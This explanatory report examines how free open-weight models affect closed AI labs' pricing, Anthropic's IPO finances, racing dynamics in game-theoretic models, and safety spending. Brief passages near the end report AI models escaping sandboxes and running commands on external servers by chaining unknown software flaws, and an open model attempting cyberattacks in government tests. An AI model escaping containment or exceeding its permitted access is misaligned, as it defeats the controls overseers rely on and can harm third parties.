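Token counts can also be a poor measure of spending, because a wordy or cheap model may produce many tokens and earn little. Liu reports that eight of OpenRouter's ten most used models in August were Chinese. But Chinese models had the largest share of spending in only seven of nearly 30 categories of work.

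### Why customers pay more for closed models

Nagle and Yue examined OpenRouter's data from May to September 2025. As Taboga reports, closed models processed about 80% of the tokens even though they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open models. Open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance.

Customers were therefore paying eight times as much for a fairly small improvement, but it could still be worth the money. Suppose a programming task uses a million tokens, so the closed model costs $1.63 more. If the open model fails on one more task in ten than the closed model does, and each failure takes $50 of a programmer's time to fix, the extra failures cost an average of $5 per task, so the closed model is the better choice. The open model would be better for sorting email if a mistake costs only a few cents.

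Nagle and Yue estimated that moving more work to open models could be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of less than $18 billion in 2025, so the estimate must cover much more than their sales. The figure shows how large the price difference could become across the whole market, but it isn't a forecast of closed labs' losses.

Taboga thinks customers also pay for reliability and to avoid the work of switching. For example, a company may have connected a coding tool to its files, given it permissions and built tests around it. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) argues that Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, is built so deeply into customers' systems that a better model from another company won't easily replace it.

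But customers do switch when they can save enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. One developer estimated that an hour of assisted coding cost about $10 with a leading American model and less than 50 cents with DeepSeek.

Hosting companies are also making open models easier for businesses to accept. The American host Fireworks offers Kimi K3 on servers in the United States and doesn't keep customers' data. The coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, so it can keep its customers without relying entirely on Claude.

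### Anthropic's accounts

The best evidence on a closed lab's margins comes from the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026, before its initial public offering. *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the company's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $4.6 billion in 2025. In November Anthropic added its third-quarter results, which showed revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026.

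| Anthropic in 2026, billions of dollars | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Computing and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 |
| Revenue per dollar of computing | 1.40 | 2.08 | 1.72 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

The first-quarter computing cost and operating result are half-year totals minus second-quarter figures. The computing total is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and the operating total, a loss of $693 million, is from Rijo's *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (2026). Computing includes both training new models and inference.

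Anthropic also reported a net loss of $104 billion for the nine months, but $94 billion of it came from accounting changes in the value of notes and other financing. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier.

#### Gross margin

*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion serving customers in the first half of 2026. With revenue of $16.3 billion, that implies a gross margin of 85%, the figure discussed in Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. A year earlier, the same cost was about $1 billion on revenue of $1.16 billion, a margin of about 12%. Epoch AI's estimate of 40% for all of 2025 falls between the two, although Epoch AI may have divided the costs differently.

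Revenue grew 14-fold over the year, while the cost of serving customers grew about 2.4-fold. If the average price per token had stayed the same, the cost of serving each token would have fallen by 83%. If the average price had halved, the cost would have fallen by about 92%. The actual fall could have been smaller, because customers may have moved to more expensive models. But savings of this size could pay for large price cuts without reducing margins.

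The 85% figure also depends on how Anthropic divides its computing costs. It spent $8.9 billion on computing in the half year, so at least $6.5 billion went to training and other uses. If Anthropic had counted another $2 billion of this as the cost of serving customers, its gross margin would have been 73%, still much higher than a year earlier.

Free models didn't stop Anthropic's gross margin from rising. They may have kept it from rising further, but nobody knows what Anthropic could have charged without them.

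#### The cost of lower prices

Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts lowered third-quarter revenue by about $600 million. With the same usage but without these reductions, revenue would have been $17.6 billion instead of $17.0 billion.

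Nolan suggests that competitors' price cuts may have contributed, but Anthropic did not say how much of the $600 million was a response to open models. Kahn reports that Anthropic offers some discounts on token prices in return for multiyear contracts with minimum payments.

The short-term computing behind Anthropic's third-quarter loss cost $5.0 billion. It was the main reason Anthropic's adjusted operating margin, which excludes charitable charges and share-based pay, fell from 19% to 15%. With the same usage and no price cuts, the margin would have been about 18%. This estimate probably overstates the effect of the cuts, because some customers would have bought less at the higher prices. Still, a small price cut can matter to a company that spends most of its gross profit on research and staff.

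Mowshowitz thinks growth slowed because customers disliked several versions of Opus and OpenAI's Astra model was impressive, and that seasonal patterns may also have reduced use. He doesn't blame free models. This is one commentator's judgment, but it is consistent with competition from OpenAI mattering at least as much as competition from Chinese labs.

Anthropic warned investors that it might have to reduce its token prices. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), it also warned that strict Western regulation could help competitors in less regulated places develop their technology faster. Companies list many possible problems in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so investors can't judge from these warnings how likely the problems are.

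Anthropic estimated that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms, according to Sacra. Removing them all could have reduced its third-quarter revenue by more than its price cuts did.

### OpenAI's reported figures

OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects it to go public in 2027. Based on press figures for 2025, OpenAI took in 38 cents for each dollar it spent, and Anthropic about 46 cents. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was taking in 97 cents, but there is no similar figure for OpenAI.

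OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in January 2026 that the company's revenue and computing had both tripled every year for three years, according to The Information. If so, each unit of computing continued to bring in about the same revenue through 2025, despite the release of R1. But her statement doesn't include the cost of that computing, and she made it months before OpenAI cut Luna's price, so Luna may be selling at a loss or still be very profitable.

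OpenAI may be less exposed than Anthropic to competition over tokens because ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by August 2026, most of whom are unlikely to download a model and rent chips to run it. OpenAI has also begun testing advertisements on ChatGPT's free version and cheaper Go subscription, which could bring in revenue that doesn't depend on API prices. Anthropic earned 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 from usage-based charges and 21% from subscriptions.

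### Growth and fixed commitments

Anthropic's growth has so far outweighed its price cuts. Customers it had in September 2025 were spending about nine times as much a year later. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $65 billion in July 2026 to $80 billion at the end of October.

Investors were still willing to provide capital after K3 appeared. In November Anthropic sold shares at $83 each, above its proposed range, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). The valuation was below the $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion that Tully reported people were expecting in October, but it was still about 19 times annualized revenue, so investors evidently expected large profits despite the free competition.

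Anthropic's finances look less comfortable when its spending commitments are compared with its customers' commitments. By November its purchase commitments and leases totaled $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About half fall due before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. Most customers have made no such commitments, and many can reduce their use or leave with little notice. Contracts for future sales came to only $13.8 billion at the end of September. The five largest customers provided about a quarter of revenue.

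Anthropic can easily make the first payments. It owed $69.8 billion over the 12 months after September 2026 and had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, even before it sold shares to the public. The payments due between the end of those 12 months and 2031 average about $116 billion a year. Annualized revenue would have to rise 45% from October's level just to match them, which would leave nothing to pay staff. That target is realistic because annualized revenue grew by slightly more than 45% in the third quarter alone, but growth has already slowed.

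Falling prices make the target harder to reach. If the average price per token halves in a year, Anthropic has to sell twice as many tokens to keep the same revenue, and nearly three times as many to increase it by 45%. If costs per token fall just as quickly, it can serve those customers without spending much more. But if prices fall because customers have better alternatives, Anthropic's contracts cost the same while its revenue falls.

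Anthropic's first-half accounts show that it had little room to cut prices. A 20% cut in all prices, with no change in use, would have reduced revenue by $3.3 billion. Adjusted operating profit was only $1.6 billion, so the company would have made a loss despite its high gross margin. To recover the lost gross profit, it would have had to sell about 31% more tokens at the same cost per token.

Evidence through late 2026 favors the first reading, because revenue and gross margin both rose sharply while open models improved. But demand for AI was growing so quickly in that period that labs could hardly find enough chips. The commitments will matter more if growth slows while open models keep improving.

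### Flagship and cheaper models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes a gross margin for each model. Their prices offer some evidence about where competition is strongest.

| Model | Change in the price of written tokens during 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | None, at $50 per million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 | Down 20%, from $25 to $20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 to Sonnet 5.5 | None, at $10, after Anthropic dropped a planned rise |
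| GPT-5.6 Terra | Down 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Down 80% |

Anthropic kept the price of its most expensive model unchanged, while OpenAI made its largest cut to a cheap one, Luna. This would make sense if free models competed mainly with cheaper closed models, since a customer who needs the best available model can't get it for free. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* similarly expects Nvidia's open models to make basic AI models cheaper. But OpenAI may have cut Luna's price because it found ways to run the model more efficiently, or because it wanted to take customers from Anthropic and Google.

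The price of an open-weight model can also suggest what a closed lab earns on a similar model. If running Sonnet 5 costs no more than the $4.40 that customers pay for GLM-5.2, Anthropic keeps at least 56% of Sonnet's $10 price for output tokens. It might keep less if Sonnet is the larger model, but Anthropic doesn't publish Sonnet's size. The comparison is harder for Fable because no open-weight model is as capable.

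More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from models no more than six months old, according to *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026). Some of these are cheaper models, so the figure doesn't show Fable's share. But it suggests Anthropic earns much of its income before free models catch up with its latest releases. If they caught up in three months instead of six, Anthropic could lose a large part of that income, even if its newest model still had a high margin at release.

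## Whether free models speed up or slow down the AI race

If free models narrow a closed lab's lead, the lab might spend less on its next model, which would slow AI development, or it might release that model sooner, with less testing. After Moonshot announced Kimi K3, people in the industry argued publicly about which effect was stronger.

### The argument after Kimi K3

Dean Ball advised the Trump White House on AI before he became OpenAI's head of strategic futures. On July 17, 2026, he wrote that open-weight models were "inherently decelerationist". If a free download soon matches every expensive new model, investors have little reason to pay for the next one. *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* (Chizhik, 2026) reports that Ball later added that open models spread existing abilities about as quickly as closed ones do, but slow the improvement of the best models. He thought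 governments might end up as the only ones paying for frontier models, and called this "full AI communism".

Ball works for a company that loses sales to free models. Tim Sweeney, the head of Epic Games, compared him to a taco company warning about the geopolitical risks of a new taco brand. But Lambert, who campaigns for open models, wrote that Ball was right about the economics. Lambert expects closed labs to have less profit to reinvest and more trouble raising money, because investors will value them lower. Both effects would delay the most powerful models.

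Lambert considers this good for society, since it leaves more time to solve safety problems and reduces a few labs' control over the technology. He doesn't expect free models to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from being among the world's most valuable companies. He also wants American companies to keep making the best models, and thinks they probably will because the United States has more capital to invest.

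Other critics disputed Ball's premises. Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, objected that Ball measured only how fast models improve. In Chilson's view, progress also includes wider access, for example when a town council can afford a capable model for the first time. His objection is about what should count as acceleration, and it does not rebut Ball's prediction about investment.

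*Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) challenges the prediction itself. Linux copied many functions of Windows, yet companies built Android and much of the cloud industry on Linux, and the profits moved to applications, data and distribution. Stout also thinks Ball contradicts himself, because free models are little threat if customers still pay for frontier models, and if customers leave, those models weren't worth their price.

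This second argument leaves out how long customers keep paying. Suppose a model costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1 billion a month until a free model matches it. The lab profits by $4 billion if its lead lasts ten months and loses $2 billion if it lasts four, although customers value the model equally in both cases. The Linux comparison also fits Ball's view better than it first seems to, because investment that moves from models to applications doesn't train the next frontier model.

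So far, AI investment has kept growing as free models have been released. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, in line with its earlier projection. Llama 2, Qwen and DeepSeek R1 were released in that period, and Anthropic's record share sale came after K3. However, investment might have grown faster without free models, and data centers can run open models as well as closed ones.

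Ball had also given a reason to expect the opposite effect. In June he argued against delaying new releases because labs have only a few months to earn good margins before competitors catch up. Suppose a model costs $2.5 billion and again earns $1 billion for each month of its lead. With a six-month lead, the lab can spend one month on safety tests and still make a $2.5 billion profit. With a three-month lead, the same tests turn a $500 million profit into a $500 million loss.

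How much of its lead a lab loses by waiting also depends on how the rival catches up. A rival that distills the lab's model can't start until the model is released, so testing delays the rival too. If the rival does its own research, it keeps advancing while the lab tests.

### How a lead pays for caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this problem mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus *s* wins, so caution slows a team down. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

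A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*. The number *e*, which the paper calls enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. To win, the follower must choose a safety level at least Δ below the leader's, which gives it a payoff of at most *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s*. The follower will therefore cut safety and overtake whenever *es* is greater than Δ. To stay ahead, the leader can afford a safety level of at most

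*s* = Δ/*e*.

If *e* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8 and the risk of disaster is 20%. If the lead shrinks to 0.2, safety falls to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60%.

Free models can affect both parts of the fraction. They shorten the lead if they help followers catch up. They may also lower *e*, because losing matters less if everyone can soon download a model as good as the winner's. If the lead and *e* both halve, the leader's safety level stays the same. The race model doesn't show which changes more, and it leaves out customers and the cost of research.

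### Gan's model of three labs

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time and computing power. In it, three labs start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and race to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab always gives 5% of its computing power to safety research. It chooses a fixed share *x* for capability research and gives the rest to customers. Computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the lab earns. Research has diminishing returns, and doubling its speed takes four times as much computing power.

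At full speed, a lab gives half its computing to capability research and finishes in 18 months. For any other share, the number of months *T* follows from

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(0.5/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

Halving the research share to 25% delays the finish only to 22.1 months, because the slower lab has more computing power when it reaches the later stages.

#### The shared hazard

Stronger models are more dangerous, and training them quickly adds to the danger. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both risks, and a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage by about 64%. Slower development gives safety researchers more time, but it also leaves each dangerous model in use for longer.

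A catastrophe at one lab destroys the future value of all three, so a lab deciding whether to speed up counts only a third of the danger it would add. Gan takes the total probability of catastrophe at full speed, 75%, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

#### The prize

One of the labs also wins a commercial prize worth half of the three labs' combined value at the end. Arriving early improves a lab's odds of winning it. A lab that arrives a year before two equal rivals has a 55% chance, compared with 33% if all three arrive together.

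A one-month delay lowers a racing lab's expected payoff by about 0.25% because the money comes later, and by another 2.5% because the lab is less likely to win. The lab counts only a third of the danger it removes, so it will accept the delay only if that month reduces its own cumulative hazard by at least about 8.3 percentage points. A cumulative hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − *e*^−*H*.

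A common rule would set the same research share for every lab. No lab would lose its place by slowing down, and the share would be set to account for all of the danger. A month of delay would then be worthwhile even if it reduced the hazard by only 0.25 points.

| | Computing for capability research | Months to finish | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
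| Labs choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

The 18-month figure is an assumption. Gan set the reward for arriving early at the level that would make labs choose a 50% research share, then calculated what a common rule would do. The 69-month figure depends heavily on how dangerous full speed is assumed to be. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the common rule allows 0.72% of computing for capability research, which gives about 48 months.

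The share of the problem that comes from the prize is also uncertain. Removing the prize's reward for speed closes 91% of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39% of that same difference if labs already count all the danger they cause. The average of these two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% at the lower danger level.

#### What free models could change

A new open-weight lab that trains its own frontier model adds a competitor to the race. In Gan's calculations, labs give 11% of their computing to capability research when two are competing, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most they can, when there are four. These figures assume that the total danger stays the same when a lab joins. If each lab adds its own danger, labs may choose to slow down as their number grows, although total risk still rises in Gan's examples.

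Free models could also make the prize smaller. If the prize shrinks by two thirds and nothing else changes, the research share drops from 50% to 8.4%, the race lasts about 29 months instead of 18, and the risk falls to 49%. Ball predicts this kind of slowdown, but here it happens because winning is worth less, not because the labs run out of money.

But the result holds only if free models reduce the prize more than they reduce the value that every surviving lab keeps. If both fall by two thirds, the labs behave exactly as before, because each compares the gain from speed with the value it could lose. Gan also assumes that computing power grows at the same rate however little the labs earn, so his model leaves out the loss of funding that Ball and Lambert expect.

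Gan's calculations also suggest that extra safety spending can reduce risk less than its size would imply. If every lab raises safety's share of computing from 5% to 25%, racing labs respond by raising capability research to 75%, the most they can. The risk falls from 75% to 54%, while the same safety share under a common rule would reduce it to 4%. In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. Gan argues that it won't slow the race because it doesn't limit their speed.

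Restraint by one lab reduces risk less than a rule that applies to all labs. If one lab cuts capability research to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is 27% as large as the one a common rule would bring.

### What would happen if labs published everything

Under Gan's Proposition 3, the race would also slow if every lab published its capability findings immediately. The labs would then advance together. A lab that did more research would help its rivals as much as itself, so it couldn't improve its odds of winning the prize.

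Each lab would also take full account of the danger. With three labs, extra research by one moves the shared frontier a third as far as the same increase by all three. The added danger and the time saved both shrink to a third, so the trade-off between them is the same as under a common rule. Each lab would prefer the same average research share, 0.06%, and the race would take 69 months.

Publishing a model's weights reveals only part of how it was made. Someone who downloads K3 can run and adapt it, but can't recover the training data or learn which experiments failed. Moonshot did describe some of its methods, which it said made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale as K2. One of them built on academic work from late 2024, and Lambert notes that related designs had spread to Qwen and Nemotron by mid-2026. Published ideas do reach competitors, but this one took well over a year to reach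 several leading models.

A delay before publication restores some of the reward for speed. By Gan's formula, a lab has a 40% chance of winning the prize if it arrives four months before two equal rivals, and a 46% chance if it arrives seven months before them.

Most of the labs that publish their research are behind the leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic can use Moonshot's papers to move faster while keeping much of their own research private. They still gain from beating each other, so if only the trailing labs publish, the leaders have nearly as much reason to race as before.

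If American labs published all their findings, Chinese labs could use them without publishing anything in return. An American lab willing to slow down alongside its domestic rivals might then speed up to stay ahead of China. Gan mentions this problem but leaves it out of the calculation.

Gan also leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoff. Labs in the model lose nothing by stopping research that would soon have won them customers, and they lose no sales when they publish. An actual lab would lose revenue in both cases, so it would be less willing to stop research or to publish. Current revenue could also slow the race, because a lab that can sell its computing time has a reason to use less of it for research. Proposition 3 shows that complete and immediate sharing would remove the reward for getting ahead, but it is weak evidence that releases such as K3 slow anyone down.

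### When labs can respond to one another

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that earn profits throughout the race and can change speed at any time. A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate *g*, below a company's top speed of 1. If either company's capability gets ahead of safety, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

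Rival companies can race at full speed forever, or they can pace themselves by advancing together only as fast as safety does. Under pacing, a company that is slightly ahead waits for its rival to catch up. If the risk is a constant *λ* whenever capability is ahead of safety, the outcome depends on two limits.

| Risk of disaster | What can last |
|---|---|
| *λ* below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Racing only |
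| *λ* between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| *λ* above (1 − *g*)*α* | Pacing, but not permanent racing by both |

For example, if *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At a risk of 0.9, both companies would earn more if both paced, but neither can get that result by pacing alone if the other will race regardless.

This changes Gan's answer because companies can slow down without a common rule and without publishing their findings. In Gan's model, each lab chooses its research share once. Here, a company can go slowly as long as its rival does and race if the rival speeds up, and the threat of a race can deter the rival from speeding up.

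Free models may slow the race by making additional capability less profitable. If *α* falls from 2 to 1.5, the limits fall to 0.25 and 0.75, and permanent racing is no longer stable at a risk of 0.9. This supports Lambert's view that lower profits could give society more time.

However, lower profits might also slow safety research, which Fudenberg and Koh assume advances at a fixed rate. With the original values, pacing is possible at a risk of 0.55. But if *g* falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the lower limit rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and only racing can last. A cut in safety spending could undo some of the slowdown that lower profits cause.

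Pacing is harder to maintain when companies hide their best models. Suppose safety advances at half of top speed and rivals see a model only six months after a company builds it. A company that races secretly for those six months gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At intermediate risk, the temptation to do this ends cooperation if the delay is too long. At low risk, pacing fails regardless of the delay, while at high risk it can survive any delay.

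Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator such as METR could track labs' internal progress. A closed lab would give up less this way than by publishing its findings, since rivals would learn how capable its model was without learning how to build it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that knowing more about rivals increases the danger. But the teams in their analysis choose a safety level only once, so they can't use the information to reward restraint.

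Open releases provide this kind of information about the followers, because anyone can test the models, but not about what the leading closed labs have built. The theory also covers only two companies, while a pacing arrangement in 2026 would have to include several American labs and probably more than one Chinese lab. Hedlin argues that the United States and China could agree more easily if both had frontier open-weight models, since each would accept comparable limits.

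### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first matched a given open one. Epoch AI estimated an average lag of three months in October 2025, using its broad index of abilities. By May 2026, the average since January was four months, or 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The best open models were improving slightly more slowly than the best closed ones.

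Other tests give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?* combined results from 17 benchmarks and found that open models were further behind when the questions were private. Developers can train a model to do well on public questions, so private ones may be a better guide to how it handles new work. The lag was smallest around the release of DeepSeek R1.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that GLM-5.2 did about as well on short hacking tasks as a four-month-old closed model. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched a closed model nearly seven months old. Running the attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the closed model. Safety training hardly interfered with AISI's tests of either open model it tried.

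| What the tests covered | Lag in months | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, October 2025 | 3 | Epoch AI |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 | Epoch AI |
| Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Hacking, open models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 | AISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 | AISI |
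| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | 7 | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 | Epoch AI |

In his newsletter Import AI (2026), Anthropic cofounder Jack Clark interpreted AISI's result as evidence that the gap was shrinking between the models companies can control and those anyone can use. But AISI cautioned that its result didn't show whether open models would match the unusually large jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

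Kimi K3 had not matched it by July. In *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the same simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, those models gained full control of the program in an average of 20 cases, while K3 did so in none.

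K3 was still a clear advance on GLM-5.2, which completed 11 steps of the attack. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The security company Irregular also found that K3 could solve some long hacking tasks that no publicly tested model could solve at the end of 2025. Closed models had first solved such tasks in early 2026.

Lambert thought K3 had reduced the general lag from 6–9 months to about 3–5 months. Mowshowitz was less impressed, pointing out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. K3's effect on share prices may therefore reflect how little investors had expected that trend to continue.

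#### Models that labs have not released

All these estimates use release dates, so they miss models that closed labs use only internally. Epoch AI infers that the true lag may therefore exceed four months, according to the technology site Tech Jack Solutions. If a lab finishes a model in March and releases it in June, an open model that matches it in July appears to be one month behind but is actually four months behind.

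This suggests that the gap is larger than the published figures show, but not necessarily that it is growing. The evidence for growth is indirect. Open models' lag on Epoch AI's general index rose slightly in early 2026, and the closed models' jump in hacking ability that April was one of the largest AISI had seen. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an internal test and run commands on servers at the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The models had combined several previously unknown software flaws, according to Stout. K3's failure to gain full control in the browser test hints at a wide gap, but the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

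Release delays make the published lag between closed and open models harder to interpret. If closed labs hold back finished models for safety tests, open models will seem to catch up even if they aren't improving any faster. Customers can buy only released models, so the published lag is the right measure for judging lost sales. But a lab deciding whether it can slow its research without losing its lead will also consider the models it hasn't released. If its lead with those models is growing, free models may reduce its income while putting less pressure on its research than the published lag implies.

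The lag also gives other people time to prepare. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts it at about six months and argues that, if closed models are aligned and open ones are dangerous, the closed models could use that time to warn people and plan a defense. Lambert also calls the lag a natural buffer. A lab that hurries its releases doesn't lengthen this buffer if open models follow at the same distance, because dangerous abilities then arrive sooner in both closed and open models.

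### Safety rules that allow for less careful rivals

Closed labs have accounted for less careful rivals in their own safety rules. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set safeguards for models that reached certain levels of dangerous capability, but it allowed Anthropic to weaken them if another developer reached, or was about to reach, such a level without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate.

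OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had a similar clause, which let OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The reasoning behind both clauses is that one more dangerous model adds little harm if people can already get another. Suppose a filter on Claude would stop 100 cyberattacks a year. If the attackers behind 90 of them would use an unprotected rival instead, the filter prevents only ten. The argument is stronger when the rival is open-weight, because its developer can't recall the copies or restore safeguards that users have removed.

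The argument is much weaker for accidents and loss of control. If two labs each have an AI system that might escape, the second adds its own danger, as in Gan's model, so a rival's carelessness would be a poor reason for a lab to relax its own precautions.

General competition at the frontier explains these clauses better than competition from free models does. Neither clause singled out open-weight models. Anthropic's came three months before DeepSeek R1, when its closest rivals were OpenAI and Google, which both kept their best models closed. OpenAI's came three months after R1, so the release may have influenced it, but the wording covered any frontier developer. Anthropic changed its policy again in February 2026, separating what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would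 set the pace. That argument also applies to closed rivals. All three documents predate K3.

Open models could still lead a lab to use such a clause. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. If open models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, then about half a year after a closed lab releases a new model with strict safeguards, an equally capable open model could be available without effective ones. The lab would then have to decide whether its safeguards still prevented enough harm to justify losing customers and using computing power to run them.

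## What closed labs spend on safety and what that spending depends on

In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then for research into controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It set up the Superalignment team to do the work. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never come close to giving it the promised 20%.

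Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have become less important, because it covered 20% of the chips the company had in 2023. OpenAI's finance chief has said that the company's computing tripled every year. At that rate, the promised amount would have been about 2% of the company's computing in 2025.

### What the labs disclose

Other public numbers are incomplete. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 people at the company were still working on the risks of human-level AI, down from about 30. This is one person's count, and it is more than two years old.

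In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying AI risks, addressing them and informing the public. He gave no figure. Anthropic also plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). It is hard to judge how much this would expand the team without knowing its current size.

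Google DeepMind's spending is even harder to see, because its parent company, Alphabet, combines the lab's costs with those of other activities. Epoch AI's estimates of OpenAI's computing costs combine safety and capability research. These figures aren't enough to determine what share of money or computing any of the three labs devotes to safety, or whether that share rose or fell after the release of R1 or K3.

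### How lost income could reach the safety budget

Suppose a lab earns a gross profit of 50 and raises 150 in new capital, then spends 5% of the total 200, or 10, on safety. A free rival model then forces it to cut prices, and its gross profit falls to 30. If it raises the same capital and keeps the same 5% share, it has 180 to spend and spends 9 on safety.

Gross profit has fallen by 40% but the safety budget by only 10%, because investors supply most of the money. If investors react by also cutting their contribution by 40%, from 150 to 90, the lab has 120 to spend and safety gets 6. Their cut reduces the safety budget by three times as much as the lost sales did.

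The result is very different if the lab has a fixed capability research plan that costs 185 and safety gets whatever remains. Safety gets 15 at first, which is more than it would get from a 5% share. But when gross profit falls to 30, the lab can't pay for its capability plan, and safety gets nothing. A lab could also set aside 10 for safety before it plans anything else.

| | Money to spend | Safety gets 5% | Safety gets what remains after 185 | Safety comes first |
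|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the free rival | 200 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| Gross profit falls to 30 | 180 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| Investors also cut capital by 40% | 120 | 6 | 0 | 10 |

### Which rule labs seem to follow

In 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team a fixed share of computing power. In practice, the team had to compete with the rest of the company for chips, so its allocation was closer to whatever was left over.

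In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have increased safety work when they thought their newest models required it. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated test environment. Anthropic decided its next generation of models needed better security and alignment than it could then provide, and moved engineers to that work. Neither lab linked these decisions to its revenue.

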